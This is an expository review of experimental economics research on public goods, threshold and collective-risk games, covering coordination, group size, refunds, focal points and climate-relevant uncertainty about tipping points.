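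*Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes a laboratory game in which players could contribute gradually. Five players had 50 tokens each, and every token in the pot paid a third of a token to each player. In each of ten rounds, players had 90 seconds to move tokens into the pot one click at a time, and the amount there when the clock ran out was their contribution. Players could take tokens back in one version of the game but not in the other. A player who adds one token loses two-thirds of a token if nobody matches it and gains two-thirds if all the others do, whereas a player who puts in all 50 at once risks losing 33.

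Fifty students played these versions while watching everyone's current contributions. Giving fell over the ten rounds in the groups that could take tokens back and stayed fairly steady in the groups that couldn't, although the difference in overall averages was not statistically significant. An increase gives others little assurance if the player can reverse it, and some players left a large sum in the pot until the last few seconds and then removed it.

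Kurzban's team then ran a second experiment with 100 new participants, who saw only the highest or only the lowest current contribution in their group. Giving rose over the rounds only when players saw the lowest contribution and could not take tokens back. In this version, players knew that everyone had committed at least the amount shown, and they couldn't see whether there was a generous member to exploit. In the groups that succeeded, most members kept their contributions about one token above the lowest, which pushed the lowest contribution up.

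Three of the five groups in this version contributed between 60 and 100 per cent of their endowments in the later rounds. The other two fell below 10 per cent. In one of them, a player gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained afterwards that this was the dominant strategy. During those rounds the lowest contribution stayed at zero, so the others couldn't tell whether they faced one free rider or four. After each round they learned the group's total but not who had given what. This group's failure is therefore a poor test of whether contributors would carry on when they know one player is free riding, as Sugden's theory allows, or would stop, as inequality aversion usually implies. With only five groups in each version, one stubborn player can also change the result a great deal.

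Levati and Zultan (2009), in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, used the real-time game to measure conditional cooperation. They worried that a schedule with a separate line for each possible average might lead participants to think their answers ought to vary. The 144 participants played in groups of four, where two members had 15 units and two had 5, with *a* = 0.5. Members could add units but not remove them. Half of the groups saw each addition as it happened, and the other half saw the contributions only at the end of the round.

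For each player, Levati and Zultan counted how many members, including the player, added a unit between one of the player's additions and the next. The count ranges from 1, if the player waits for no one, to 4, if the player waits for everyone. In groups with live information it averaged 1.9 for richer members and 2.3 for poorer ones, compared with 1.5 and 1.6 in the other groups. Groups with live information also gave more, 24.9 units out of 40 compared with 19.8, but giving declined over the four rounds in both kinds of group.

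So small steps limit what a willing contributor can lose, but Levati and Zultan point out that selfish players should still give nothing. Whoever makes the last addition would do better to skip it, and the player before can foresee that.

### Coordination without free riding

In the linear game, players may hold back because they want to exploit the others or only because they fear being exploited. The weakest-link game, in which players pick a number from 1 to 7, removes the first motive, because nobody gains by picking a lower number than the rest.

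In the experiments reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 students played this game for ten rounds and learned the lowest number after each one. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that the students' first choices varied widely, but after the third round the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were picking 1.

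The students had understood the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of picking a high number, 84 per cent picked 7 immediately, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent were picking 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds, but when partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

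Group size matters so much because each player needs more confidence in every other player as the group grows. Suppose the others will each pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 earns $1.30 if they all pick 7 and $0.10 otherwise, while picking 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Picking 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half. A player with one partner needs to be just over 50 per cent confident that the partner will pick 7, while a player with fifteen others needs to be more than 95 per cent confident in each of them.

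Later experimenters found the same effect. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several versions of the game and gives the lowest number in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fixed pairs) | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

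The collapse depends on the rule that one low choice hurts everyone. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran a related game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice and on how close each player came to it. Nearly all the groups of nine settled on their first median and stayed there, although everyone would have earned more at a higher number. A single cautious player can't move the median much, so these groups didn't fall to the lowest number.

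### Avoiding or reversing the collapse

An obvious remedy is to make high numbers cheaper or more rewarding. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) report in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* that several experimenters have improved coordination this way in groups of four, but not to the best outcome. In a larger group, the gains from a temporary change may not last. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's students went back to choosing 1 after the change ended.

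Weber started some groups with two players, who played alone for several rounds and nearly always reached 7. Weber then added newcomers, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve players. In nine of these sessions the newcomers had watched the group's earlier results. When these nine groups reached full size, three still had a minimum of 7, three had minimums of 3, 4 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All five groups that started with twelve players fell to 1. So did all three groups that grew by adding people who didn't know the group's history, which suggests that the newcomers' knowledge mattered as well as the slow growth.

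In one of the groups that failed, the minimum had dropped by one as newcomers joined. Members began to expect this and lowered their own choices in advance, so they coordinated very well, but on lower and lower choices.

Weber's method helps a group maintain a good start but, as Weber says, does not help a large group that is already stuck. Riedl and colleagues found that letting players choose whom to play with was a more powerful remedy. Groups of eight or 24 played for 30 rounds and could see everyone's past choices. In some groups, each player also proposed a set of partners, and two players interacted only if each had proposed the other. In these groups, a player's payoff depended on the lowest number chosen among their partners and shrank in proportion if they had fewer partners.

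Of the eight groups of eight players that could not choose their partners, four quickly sank towards 1 and three reached 7 for part of the game. Nine of the ten groups of eight that could choose had a minimum of 7 within the first ten rounds. The groups of 24 coordinated on 7 only when they could choose partners, and then did so quickly. Players used the choice mostly to shut out people who picked low numbers. When a player had picked the lowest number in a partner's circle, that partner dropped them in the next round 38.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.6 per cent for players who had picked at least as high a number as the partner. Of the lowest players who were shut out, 72 per cent then raised their number. Dropping someone lowered the excluder's own earnings about half the time, but by the later rounds hardly anyone needed to do it.

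This remedy works only if a group can cut a member off from the benefit, as an airline alliance can drop a careless airport. A group that shares a river or a climate can't do that, because a household that refuses to help clean the river still gets the clean water. The result is therefore encouraging for clubs and networks, but applies much less to public goods in the strict sense.

### Group size and the return on giving

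In the weakest-link game, each extra member is another person who might lower everyone's payoff by contributing too little. In the linear game, an extra member benefits everyone by contributing and does no direct harm by giving nothing. The economist Mancur Olson nevertheless argued in 1965 that large groups will rarely provide public goods, because each member's contribution has so little effect on what that member receives.

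To test this, Weimann and colleagues linked their four laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 people could play together for ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of their money that members gave in some of the combinations tried.

| Group size (n) | Return *a* | *a* − 1/n | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
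| 20 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 25.3% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Members of groups of 100 with *a* = 0.04 got back only 4 cents for each euro they gave, yet they gave nearly as much as members of groups of eight, who got back 25 cents. Increasing the group from 60 to 100 raised giving slightly. Halving the return from 0.04 to 0.02 cut giving by about two-fifths.

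Weimann's team explains the pattern by the difference between *a* and 1/n, the return above which giving benefits the group. They suggest that a larger difference makes it more obvious that everyone gains if everyone gives. Consistent with this, the groups of 20 and 100 in which the difference was 0.01 gave similar amounts. The total return to the group doesn't predict giving as well. A euro given produces 2 euros for the group both with eight players at *a* = 0.25 and with 100 players at *a* = 0.02, but the groups of eight gave twice as much. The experimenters didn't measure how obvious the gains were to participants, so that part of the explanation is a conjecture.

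The results contradict the strongest version of Olson's claim, since people in large groups gave far more than nothing. They are less encouraging about whether groups can sustain a public good, because the groups of 60 and 100 in the table were giving less than 8 per cent by the last round. With only eight groups of each kind, the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate difference between small and large groups.

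In their later CO2 experiment, groups of up to 60 people decided how much to spend on European emission permits, which the experimenters then withdrew from use. Participants responded to one another's contributions in the first few rounds and then kept their own giving steady, without the usual decline. The researchers suggest that people were comparing themselves with everyone whose emissions matter, most of whom were outside the laboratory. The difference in payoffs may also have contributed, because people who gave nothing didn't collect money from the others' contributions, so contributors had less reason to feel exploited by anyone in the room.

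## Laboratory groups that must split the cost of a fixed target

Although a fixed target removes much of the temptation to free ride, groups in threshold experiments often fail to reach it. *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) puts the usual success rate at around 40 to 60 per cent, even among experienced players. This is puzzling, since group members could split the cost equally.

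Croson and Marks (1999), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, study how contributions depend on the step return, which is the good's total value to the group divided by the target. Four households that each value a dredged river at 30 and need to raise 40 between them have a step return of 120/40, or 3. Croson and Marks pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and then ran their own with low, medium and high step returns. People gave more when the step return was higher, just as they give more in the linear game when *a* is higher. A high step return gives a group more reason to reach the target, but it doesn't settle how members should split the cost.

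Croson and Marks (2001), in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested whether recommending a contribution to each player helps groups fund the good. Recommendations clearly made success more likely when the good was worth more to some players than to others, but had a less convincing effect when everyone valued it equally. Alberti and Cartwright report that recommendations raised the success rate of the unequal groups from 48 to 57 per cent, the level that equal groups reached without them. Most players didn't contribute the recommended amount, so many groups don't adopt a sensible split even when the experimenter suggests one.

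### Why an equal split may not be focal enough

Schelling proposed the idea of a focal point in 1960. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains that he had in mind games that mix common interest with conflict, and that he expected rational players to reach agreement in them quite often. Splitting a fixed cost is such a game, because all the group's members want the good but each would like to pay less for it.

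Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, gives a way of working out when an option should be focal. It treats the rules and payoffs of a game separately from the labels by which players recognise their options. Suppose an adviser gives each player a rule for choosing among the options as that player sees them. The advice is a collectively rational recommendation if it meets two conditions:

- if everyone follows it, each player i can expect some payoff uᵢ*;
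- if anyone departs from it, every player j expects strictly less than uⱼ*, whatever the others do.

This is a much stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium, because a departure must hurt everyone, even if the others change their choices as well. A game can have at most one such recommendation, because if it had two, everyone would have to do better under each than under the other.

For example, two friends want to meet in a town with one station and two cafés, but they haven't arranged where. They have no shared way of telling the cafés apart. If both follow the advice "go to the station", they are certain to meet, but if either goes to a café, they meet half the time at best. The advice is therefore collectively rational.

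Alberti and Cartwright apply this test to threshold games. Suppose five players have 50 units each, the target is 100, and each player gets 40 if the group reaches it. If the group falls short, everyone gets their money back. Under an equal split, each player pays 20 and ends with 50 − 20 + 40 = 70.

Advising each player to pay 20 is stable, but it isn't collectively rational. If one player pays 15 and another pays 25, the group still reaches the target, and the first player ends with 75 instead of 70. Every other exact division of the 100 units also fails, because somebody would always pay less under a different one. Advice that misses or overshoots the target fails too, since at least one player would do better under some exact division. The standard threshold game therefore has no collectively rational recommendation.

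The game has many equilibria. In whole units, the five players can raise exactly 100 in about 1.7 million ways without anyone paying more than 40. Groups rarely reach one exactly. According to Alberti and Cartwright, those that do are no more likely to do so again in later rounds, probably because at least one player starts trying to pay less.

### Requiring everyone to name the same split

In what Alberti and Cartwright call the full agreement game, each player writes down a list of what each of the five should pay. The group gets the good only if all five lists are identical and the payments on each list add up to at least 100. Otherwise everyone keeps their 50 units.

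Requiring all five players to write the same list of contributions seems to make agreement harder, but it also makes trying for a cheaper share much less attractive. Suppose Ann writes 0 for herself and 25 for everyone else, which would leave her with 90. The other four must write the same list, but the players are anonymous, so even if all four are willing to let someone else pay nothing, they don't know whom to choose. Each has a one in four chance of picking Ann, so the chance that all four pick her is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Her expected payoff is 50 + 40/256, or about 50.2, compared with 70 under the equal split. The other four can expect even less than she does. Players can agree on the equal split without knowing who is who, because everyone writes 20 for each player.

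Alberti and Cartwright prove that the equal split is the only collectively rational recommendation in this game, provided that the players can't tell one another apart and that

T/(nV) < 1 − [1/(n−1)]ⁿ⁻¹

where T is the target, n is the number of players and V is the benefit to each. The left side is the cost of the good as a fraction of its total value, here 100/200 = 0.5. The right side is 1 − 1/256, so the condition holds easily. With three players, the cost has to be below three-quarters of the value. With two players the right side is zero, and the condition can't hold. In a pair, "you pay all of it" is as clear as "we each pay half", because there is only one person it can refer to.

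The result also depends on how players describe their contributions. If they name shares of what they own instead of amounts, the proportional split replaces the equal one. If everyone knows who is rich and who is poor, "the rich pay more" becomes as clear as "we all pay the same", and no recommendation passes the test.

Alberti and Cartwright tested whether real groups benefit in an experiment with 215 people at the University of Kent. Groups of five had a target of 125 units. Each member gained 50 units if the group reached the target and got their contribution back if it did not. The groups first played ten rounds in which every player had 55 units. The experimenters then formed new groups for ten rounds in which three players had 45 and two had 70, and again for ten rounds in which three had 25 and two had 100. An equal share of the target was 25 units throughout.

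In the standard game, players chose only their own contribution and afterwards learned the group's total. In a version with feedback, they also learned what each member had given. In the "vector" game, each player listed a contribution for every member of the group, and everyone saw all the lists afterwards, but only each player's entry for themselves counted. In the full agreement game, the lists had to match. Comparing the vector and full agreement games therefore separates the effect of having to agree from the effect of being able to make suggestions. For these two games, the experimenters also ran sessions that hid which player had which endowment.

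The table shows how often groups got the good in the first five and last five rounds of each part.

| Game | Groups in each part | Equal endowments | Unequal endowments | Very unequal endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 55% → 45% | 40% → 75% | 25% → 50% |
| Standard with feedback | 4 | 90% → 60% | 80% → 60% | 55% → 55% |
| Vector | 12 | 73% → 53% | 50% → 53% | 33% → 28% |
| Full agreement | 12 | 17% → 53% | 22% → 67% | 37% → 73% |
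| Vector, endowments hidden | 5 | 44% → 52% | 48% → 56% | 68% → 80% |
| Full agreement, endowments hidden | 6 | 20% → 47% | 27% → 70% | 57% → 87% |

Full agreement groups almost never succeeded in the opening round of each part, but then improved. They only caught up with the vector groups when endowments were equal, but overtook them when endowments were unequal. Over all thirty rounds, the full agreement groups succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the vector groups 49 per cent, so the full agreement rule helped only groups that had time to learn.

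Vector groups failed because they didn't raise enough money. Full agreement groups usually offered more than enough, averaging 163 units in the first part against a target of 125, but failed because their lists differed. Once they found a common list, they tended to keep it. Of the 52 full agreement groups, 27 got the good in every round after their first success, compared with 6 of 51 vector groups. This fits the idea that a player who has to match everyone else's list has little hope of a better deal.

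Most of the successful groups settled on 25 each, although some agreed on 30 or even 40 for a margin of safety. More surprisingly, all but one of the groups that were coordinating by the end of the part with very unequal endowments also split the cost equally. A player with 25 units then contributed everything and ended with 50, while a player with 100 ended with 125. In the one exception, poorer members contributed 9 each and richer members 49.

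Inequality didn't lower success under full agreement, which rose from 35 to 44 to 55 per cent over the three parts. But every group played the parts in the same order, so practice may have hidden any harm that inequality did. Alberti and Cartwright reply that practice should then have helped the other groups too, and those groups did worse in the later parts. Success did fall in the main vector sessions, but it rose from 48 to 74 per cent in the vector sessions with hidden endowments. The experiment therefore shows that poor members will often accept an equal split when the alternative is getting nothing, but it doesn't show that inequality is harmless.

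The rule also needs an institution that can stop members from going ahead without agreement, as in an apartment building where every resident must consent to a repair. The world's governments have no such institution, since any country can cut its emissions whatever the others do.

### Refunds, bonuses and rebates

In the Kent experiment, players got their money back when the group fell short. Without a refund, players also risk losing what they give. In the example with five players and a target of 100, suppose a player thinks that the other four will either give exactly 80 in total or fall short of it. Giving 20 leaves the player with 70 if the others give 80 and 30 if they don't, while giving nothing leaves 50 for certain. Giving is worthwhile only if the chance that the others give 80 is above one half. If each of the four decides independently, the player has to be about 84 per cent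 sure of each one. With a refund, giving 20 leaves the player with 70 or 50, so it is worthwhile at any chance above zero.

In a 1989 experiment, Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker studied people's reluctance to contribute first, which they and Sugden call the assurance problem. Some groups got no refund if they missed their target. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) report in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* that 31 per cent of these groups reached a target equal to 44 per cent of their money, 27 per cent reached a target of 87 per cent, and 15 per cent reached a target that required all of it.

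The usual remedy is an assurance contract, in which people pay only if the total reaches the target. *Assurance Contracts* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a lighthouse, which is useless until it is complete. People hold back partly because they would like others to pay for it and partly because their money may go into a lighthouse that is never finished. The contract addresses the second concern. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way.

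In the threshold experiments of Cadsby and Maynes, a refund helped groups reach the target, especially a high one. A high target discouraged only the groups without a refund. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested refunds in a game where contributions pay a return from the first unit, as in the linear game, and a higher return once the group reaches a threshold. Almost all groups reached it. Automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly, and refunds that players could choose to claim afterwards did relatively poorly. These results can be reconciled with the earlier ones because a unit given in this game is never entirely wasted, and groups that nearly always succeed have little need for insurance against failure.

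A refund doesn't settle who pays what, though, and it still allows the failures that Bagnoli and Lipman needed a refinement to rule out. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, also point out that assurance contracts can fail because people don't coordinate. Their solution is to pay contributors a bonus on top of the refund, but only if the project fails. With a bonus of 5, a player who offers 20 while the others offer nothing ends with 55 instead of 50, so it is no longer stable for everyone to offer nothing. In their laboratory experiment, offering the bonus to early contributors made projects succeed more often.

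A group can also collect more than its target. Marks and Croson's *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good* compares three rules for handling the excess. Suppose a group with a target of 100 collects 120. With no rebate, the extra 20 is lost. With a proportional rebate, contributors share it in proportion to what they gave, so someone who gave 24 gets 4 back. With a utilization rebate, the group spends it on more of the good. Contributions were highest under the utilization rebate, as one would expect, since players who give too much under this rule still get something for it. But larger totals don't mean that players became better at agreeing on shares.

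### Several goods competing for the same money

In the experiments described so far, players knew which good they were paying for. In October 2014, Kickstarter alone listed 6,802 projects seeking money, many of them similar. When contributors face such a choice, they have to agree on which project to fund as well as how much each will pay.

Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi had 240 people in Bologna play in fixed groups of four for twelve rounds. Each player had 55 tokens per round and earned 2 points for every token kept. If the group put at least 132 tokens into a good, every member earned 1 point per token in it, plus a bonus of 30 points. If it put in less, the tokens were lost. If all four members put an equal share of 33 tokens into one good, each earned 206 points, compared with 110 if nobody gave anything. No group had enough tokens to fund more than one good.

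Some groups had a single good. Others had four, which were identical except where the experimenters made one stand out.

| Goods on offer | Success in round 1 | Success in all rounds | Average contribution (tokens) | Average earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 81% | 37.4 | 189 |
| Four identical | 0% | 48% | 28.3 | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 75% | 81% | 36.2 | 188 |
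| Four, one suggested at random | 58% | 63% | 30.2 | 166 |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 0% | 38% | 27.2 | 130 |

The groups with a single good succeeded much more often than the 40 to 60 per cent usual in threshold experiments. Corazzini and colleagues attribute this to the generous bonus. The step return was also high, about 2.5, since a good that cost the group 264 points in forgone earnings returned 648.

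Adding three identical goods cut the success rate from 81 to 48 per cent. None of the twelve groups succeeded in the first round, because members sent their tokens to different goods. Members also gave less in total. When one good had a higher bonus than the other three, the problem disappeared, because everyone could tell which good the others would choose.

A message that named one of four identical goods at random helped members pick the same one almost immediately. These groups had a success rate of 63 per cent, between the rates for groups with one good and groups with four identical goods. With twelve groups of each kind, neither overall difference was statistically significant. Although the message helped members agree on which good to fund, more players in these groups gave nothing than in the groups where one good had a higher bonus.

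In one case, groups had four goods, one with a bonus of 30 and three with a bonus of 40. The good with the lower bonus was the only one that players could pick out with certainty, and it was worth exactly as much as the good in the groups that had only one. If everyone had chosen it, they could have done as well as those groups. Instead they pursued the extra 10 points and spread their tokens over the three better goods. They earned 130 points on average, compared with 189 in the single-good groups. In the first four rounds they averaged 69 points, less than the 110 they would have earned by giving nothing. A focal point evidently does little to help players coordinate when slightly better options are available.

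The tight budget did not cause the problem, which also appeared in another version with four identical goods where each player had 220 tokens, enough for the group to fund all four. Groups funded at least one good 77 per cent of the time, but all four only 24 per cent. Players contributed about 44 per cent of their tokens, compared with 68 per cent in the groups with one good.

Members could avoid splitting their money among too many goods by giving it to one person who chooses the good. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2020) found that this helped only if that person, the intermediary, had to pass on every token received. Abraham, Corazzini and colleagues studied how much freedom an intermediary can have in *Coordinating Donations via an Intermediary* (2023). Their 320 participants played a similar game in groups of four, with twelve goods to choose from. In each round, the computer randomly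 chose one member as the intermediary, and the other three could send that person tokens before everyone contributed. Depending on the version, the intermediary had to put at least 0, 20 or 80 per cent of the tokens received into the goods.

If the three others send 77 tokens between them, the intermediary holds 132 and can fund a good alone, earning 162 points. Under the 20 per cent rule, the intermediary could instead keep 116.6 tokens, worth 233 points. Under the 80 per cent rule, the intermediary could keep at most 70.4 tokens, worth only 141 points. Funding the good earns more here as long as the required share is above about 66 per cent. Consistent with this, the 20 per cent rule made no difference, while the 80 per cent rule increased contributions and made groups more successful at funding a good.

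Abraham and colleagues then charged the intermediary an overhead cost of 20, 35 or 50 points. Everyone knew about the cost, and the intermediary bore it whether or not the group succeeded. Members became less willing to send tokens to the intermediary, and the benefit of the 80 per cent rule vanished, even though a cost that nobody could recover shouldn't have affected anyone's choices. The same happened when the cost was negligible. The researchers suggest that members see someone who starts the round worse off than they do as less trustworthy. But the cost did harm even when the intermediary had to pass on everything, so fear that the intermediary would keep the money can't fully explain the result.

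## Laboratory groups that face a shared risk of loss

In most threshold experiments, a group that reaches its target wins a prize. Climate policy is closer to the reverse, because countries pay to avoid losing what they already have. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues built the collective-risk game on this idea in 2008. Six players each start with €40 and play ten rounds. In each round, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, a random draw decides whether all six lose their remaining money. The chance of losing it is 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version, and players know it from the start.

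The target is half of the group's money, so a player who gives €2 in every round pays an equal share of €20 and keeps €20. About half of the groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The groups that failed at the highest risk came close to the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, call a narrow miss the worst possible outcome. If a group facing that risk raises €118, its members have about €20 each and a 10 per cent chance of keeping it, an expected value of about €2. If nobody had given anything, each would have had a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40, an expected value of €4.

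Researchers have since rerun the game with variations. For example, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players unequal starting sums, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let players exchange messages, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used language models in place of people.

### How high the risk must be

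A player who gives x euros over the whole game ends with 40 − x if the group reaches €120. If it doesn't, the group loses everything with probability p, so the player ends with (1 − p) × (40 − x) on average.

It is stable for nobody to give anything, because one player with €40 can't raise €120 alone and would only waste the money. A total between zero and €120 isn't stable, since anyone who gave would have done better to keep the money. Nor is a total above €120, since somebody could give less and the group would still reach the target. The only other possibility is a total of exactly €120. A player who then gives any less makes the group miss, so the best alternative is to give nothing, which is worth (1 − p) × 40. Paying x is therefore worthwhile as long as

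40 − x ≥ (1 − p) × 40, or x ≤ 40p.

Nobody will give more than €40 times p, the risk of loss. Six players can raise at most €240p, so they can reach €120 only if p is at least one half.

The table applies this to the three risks in the original game and to the 60 per cent risk that later experimenters used. The last column assumes that a player expects the other five either to give exactly €100 in total or to fall far short. It shows how likely the €100 total must be for the player to do better by giving €20 than by giving nothing.

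| Chance of loss | Most that any player will give | Average payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Confidence needed to give €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €36 | €4 | €20 | 11% |
| 60% | €24 | €16 | €20 | 67% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | 100% |
| 10% | €4 | €36 | €20 | never worthwhile |

The groups facing a 10 per cent risk of loss were therefore right to miss the target. Giving nothing is the only equilibrium at that risk, and it is also the social optimum, because six players who give nothing end with €216 between them on average, while six who reach the target end with €120. At 50 per cent, an equal share earns exactly as much as giving nothing, so the slightest doubt about the others makes giving nothing the better choice. Unsurprisingly, only one group in ten reached the target.

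The failures at 90 per cent are harder to explain. Every player gains a great deal if the group succeeds, and even a one in nine chance of success is enough to justify paying €20. But the equal split is only one of many stable divisions. In the most unequal one, three players give €36 each and the other three give €4. Those who give €36 end with €4, the average they would keep if nobody gave, while the others end with €36. Playing in rounds also lets players hold out for a better deal. If the account stands at €112 before the last round, two players have to give €4 each or four have to give €2, and each of the six would rather leave it to the others. Such standoffs would produce narrow misses like those Milinski's team saw, though the results don't show that they were the cause. Groups in ordinary threshold games, which have to solve the same problem of division, also usually succeed about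 half the time.

### A target that nobody knows exactly

Players in Milinski's game know that €120 is enough, but the amount of warming that would make a polar ice sheet collapse is unknown. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied how much uncertainty about the target a group can tolerate.

The 500 participants, students in Magdeburg, played in groups of ten. Each had ten cheap poker chips, which cost €0.10 each to contribute, and ten expensive ones, which cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the target, each member lost €15. In one version the target was 150 chips. In the other four, a computerised spinning wheel set the target after everyone had contributed, with all values equally likely between 145 and 155, 140 and 160,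 135 and 165, or 100 and 200, depending on the version. The average target was 150 in every version. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and announced a personal pledge, neither of which was binding. Each group played once for real money, after five practice rounds with changing partners.

Within the uncertain range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by the same amount. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip makes disaster 10 percentage points less likely, which is worth €1.50 to the player who gives it. Adding the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €1.55 and costs €1. If the range is 20 chips wide, one more chip makes disaster only 5 points less likely and is worth €0.80, so a selfish player keeps it. The dividing line is where a chip is worth exactly what it costs:

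15 ÷ range + 0.05 = 1, which gives a range of 15.8 chips.

Below that line, giving enough to be completely safe is stable, and the members only have to coordinate on doing so. Above it, they face a cooperation problem, because the only equilibrium is that nobody gives anything, even though the group would still gain from being safe. With a range of 100 chips, each additional expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to each member, or €2 to all ten.

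Uncertainty about the size of the damage doesn't have this effect. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips but not whether falling short will cost each member €10 or €20, the last chip needed still prevents the whole loss. That loss averages €15, so each member has as strong a reason to give the chip as when the loss is certain to be €15. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip only reduces the chance of the loss, and if the range of possible thresholds is wide enough, that reduction is worth less than the chip. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg had already found that groups coped with uncertainty about the damage, while cooperation collapsed under uncertainty about the threshold. The versions in the table with the narrowest and widest ranges come from that experiment.

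| Target | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who gave at least their pledge | Group totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 136 to 159 | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 148 to 160 | 4 groups certainly safe, 6 with a 30 to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 80 to 139 | no group had any chance |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 68 to 130 | no group had any chance |
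| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 55 to 107 | 1 group had a 7% chance |

The sharp drop between the second and third rows is close to where the theory predicts it. The drop is more striking because players in the 145 to 155 version had no obvious share to settle on. They needed 155 chips to be sure of avoiding the loss, and ten people can't split 155 equally in whole chips. Nearly half of them gave 16, which would leave five chips to spare if everyone did it.

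The theory is less accurate on amounts. It predicted that players above the dividing line would give nothing, but they gave between 8 and 12 chips on average. Part of this is easy to explain, because a cheap chip costs its giver only €0.05 after the return, and at the widest range the most common contribution was the ten cheap chips. But at the range of 140 to 160, a third of the players gave 16 chips, their full share of a safe total. The best of these groups reached only 139, so the expensive chips did not reduce the risk.

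Earlier experimenters had mostly found that uncertainty about the target reduced contributions only when the range became very wide. Barrett and Dannenberg's result needn't contradict theirs, because the dividing line depends on the payoffs. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 chips to 31.6. The number therefore can't be applied to climate policy, and Barrett and Dannenberg say that a real-world estimate would need further research. But the same logic applies, so research that narrows the estimated range of a tipping point will make cooperation easier only if it narrows the range enough to cross the line. Otherwise, Barrett and Dannenberg argue, countries need some means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The laboratory equivalent is to let a group vote on a contribution that binds everyone.

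### Giving early or late

With ten rounds to reach €120, players also have to decide when to give. A euro counts the same toward the target in any round, but an early contribution shows goodwill and also reduces the pressure on others to give. A player who waits can see how much is still needed before contributing.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the game with players whose rules set each round's contribution according to how much the group had raised so far. The players played many games in groups of six, and the rules that earned the most spread through the population. At high risk, the rule that took over was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the full equal share in the second half. Players who gave a steady amount in each round were quickly displaced. When the common account earned enough interest, early contributions became worth more and most of the giving moved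 to the first half. Varying the target at random cut the success rate from 95 per cent to 80, and adding more noise cut it to 50, in line with Barrett and Dannenberg's results.

*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) simulated players, mostly in pairs, who could suffer losses in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one unpredictable round. Contributions reduced the risk in later rounds but couldn't recover earlier losses. Players did best by waiting when the loss could come only in the last round and the risk fell steeply once contributions passed a certain level. When losses could recur or come at any time, players who gave early did better. This held even when one player in the pair was richer or stood to lose a larger share.

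Human players don't seem to delay their contributions as the simulated ones do. Wicker (2025), in *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, ran a shorter version of Milinski's game with 300 students at Tilburg University. Players in groups of five had 36 units each, and each group had nine rounds to raise 90 units, with a 70 per cent chance of losing everything if it failed. In the standard version, the average group gave 27.7 units in the first three rounds and 25.8 in the last three, so contributions hardly varied over time.

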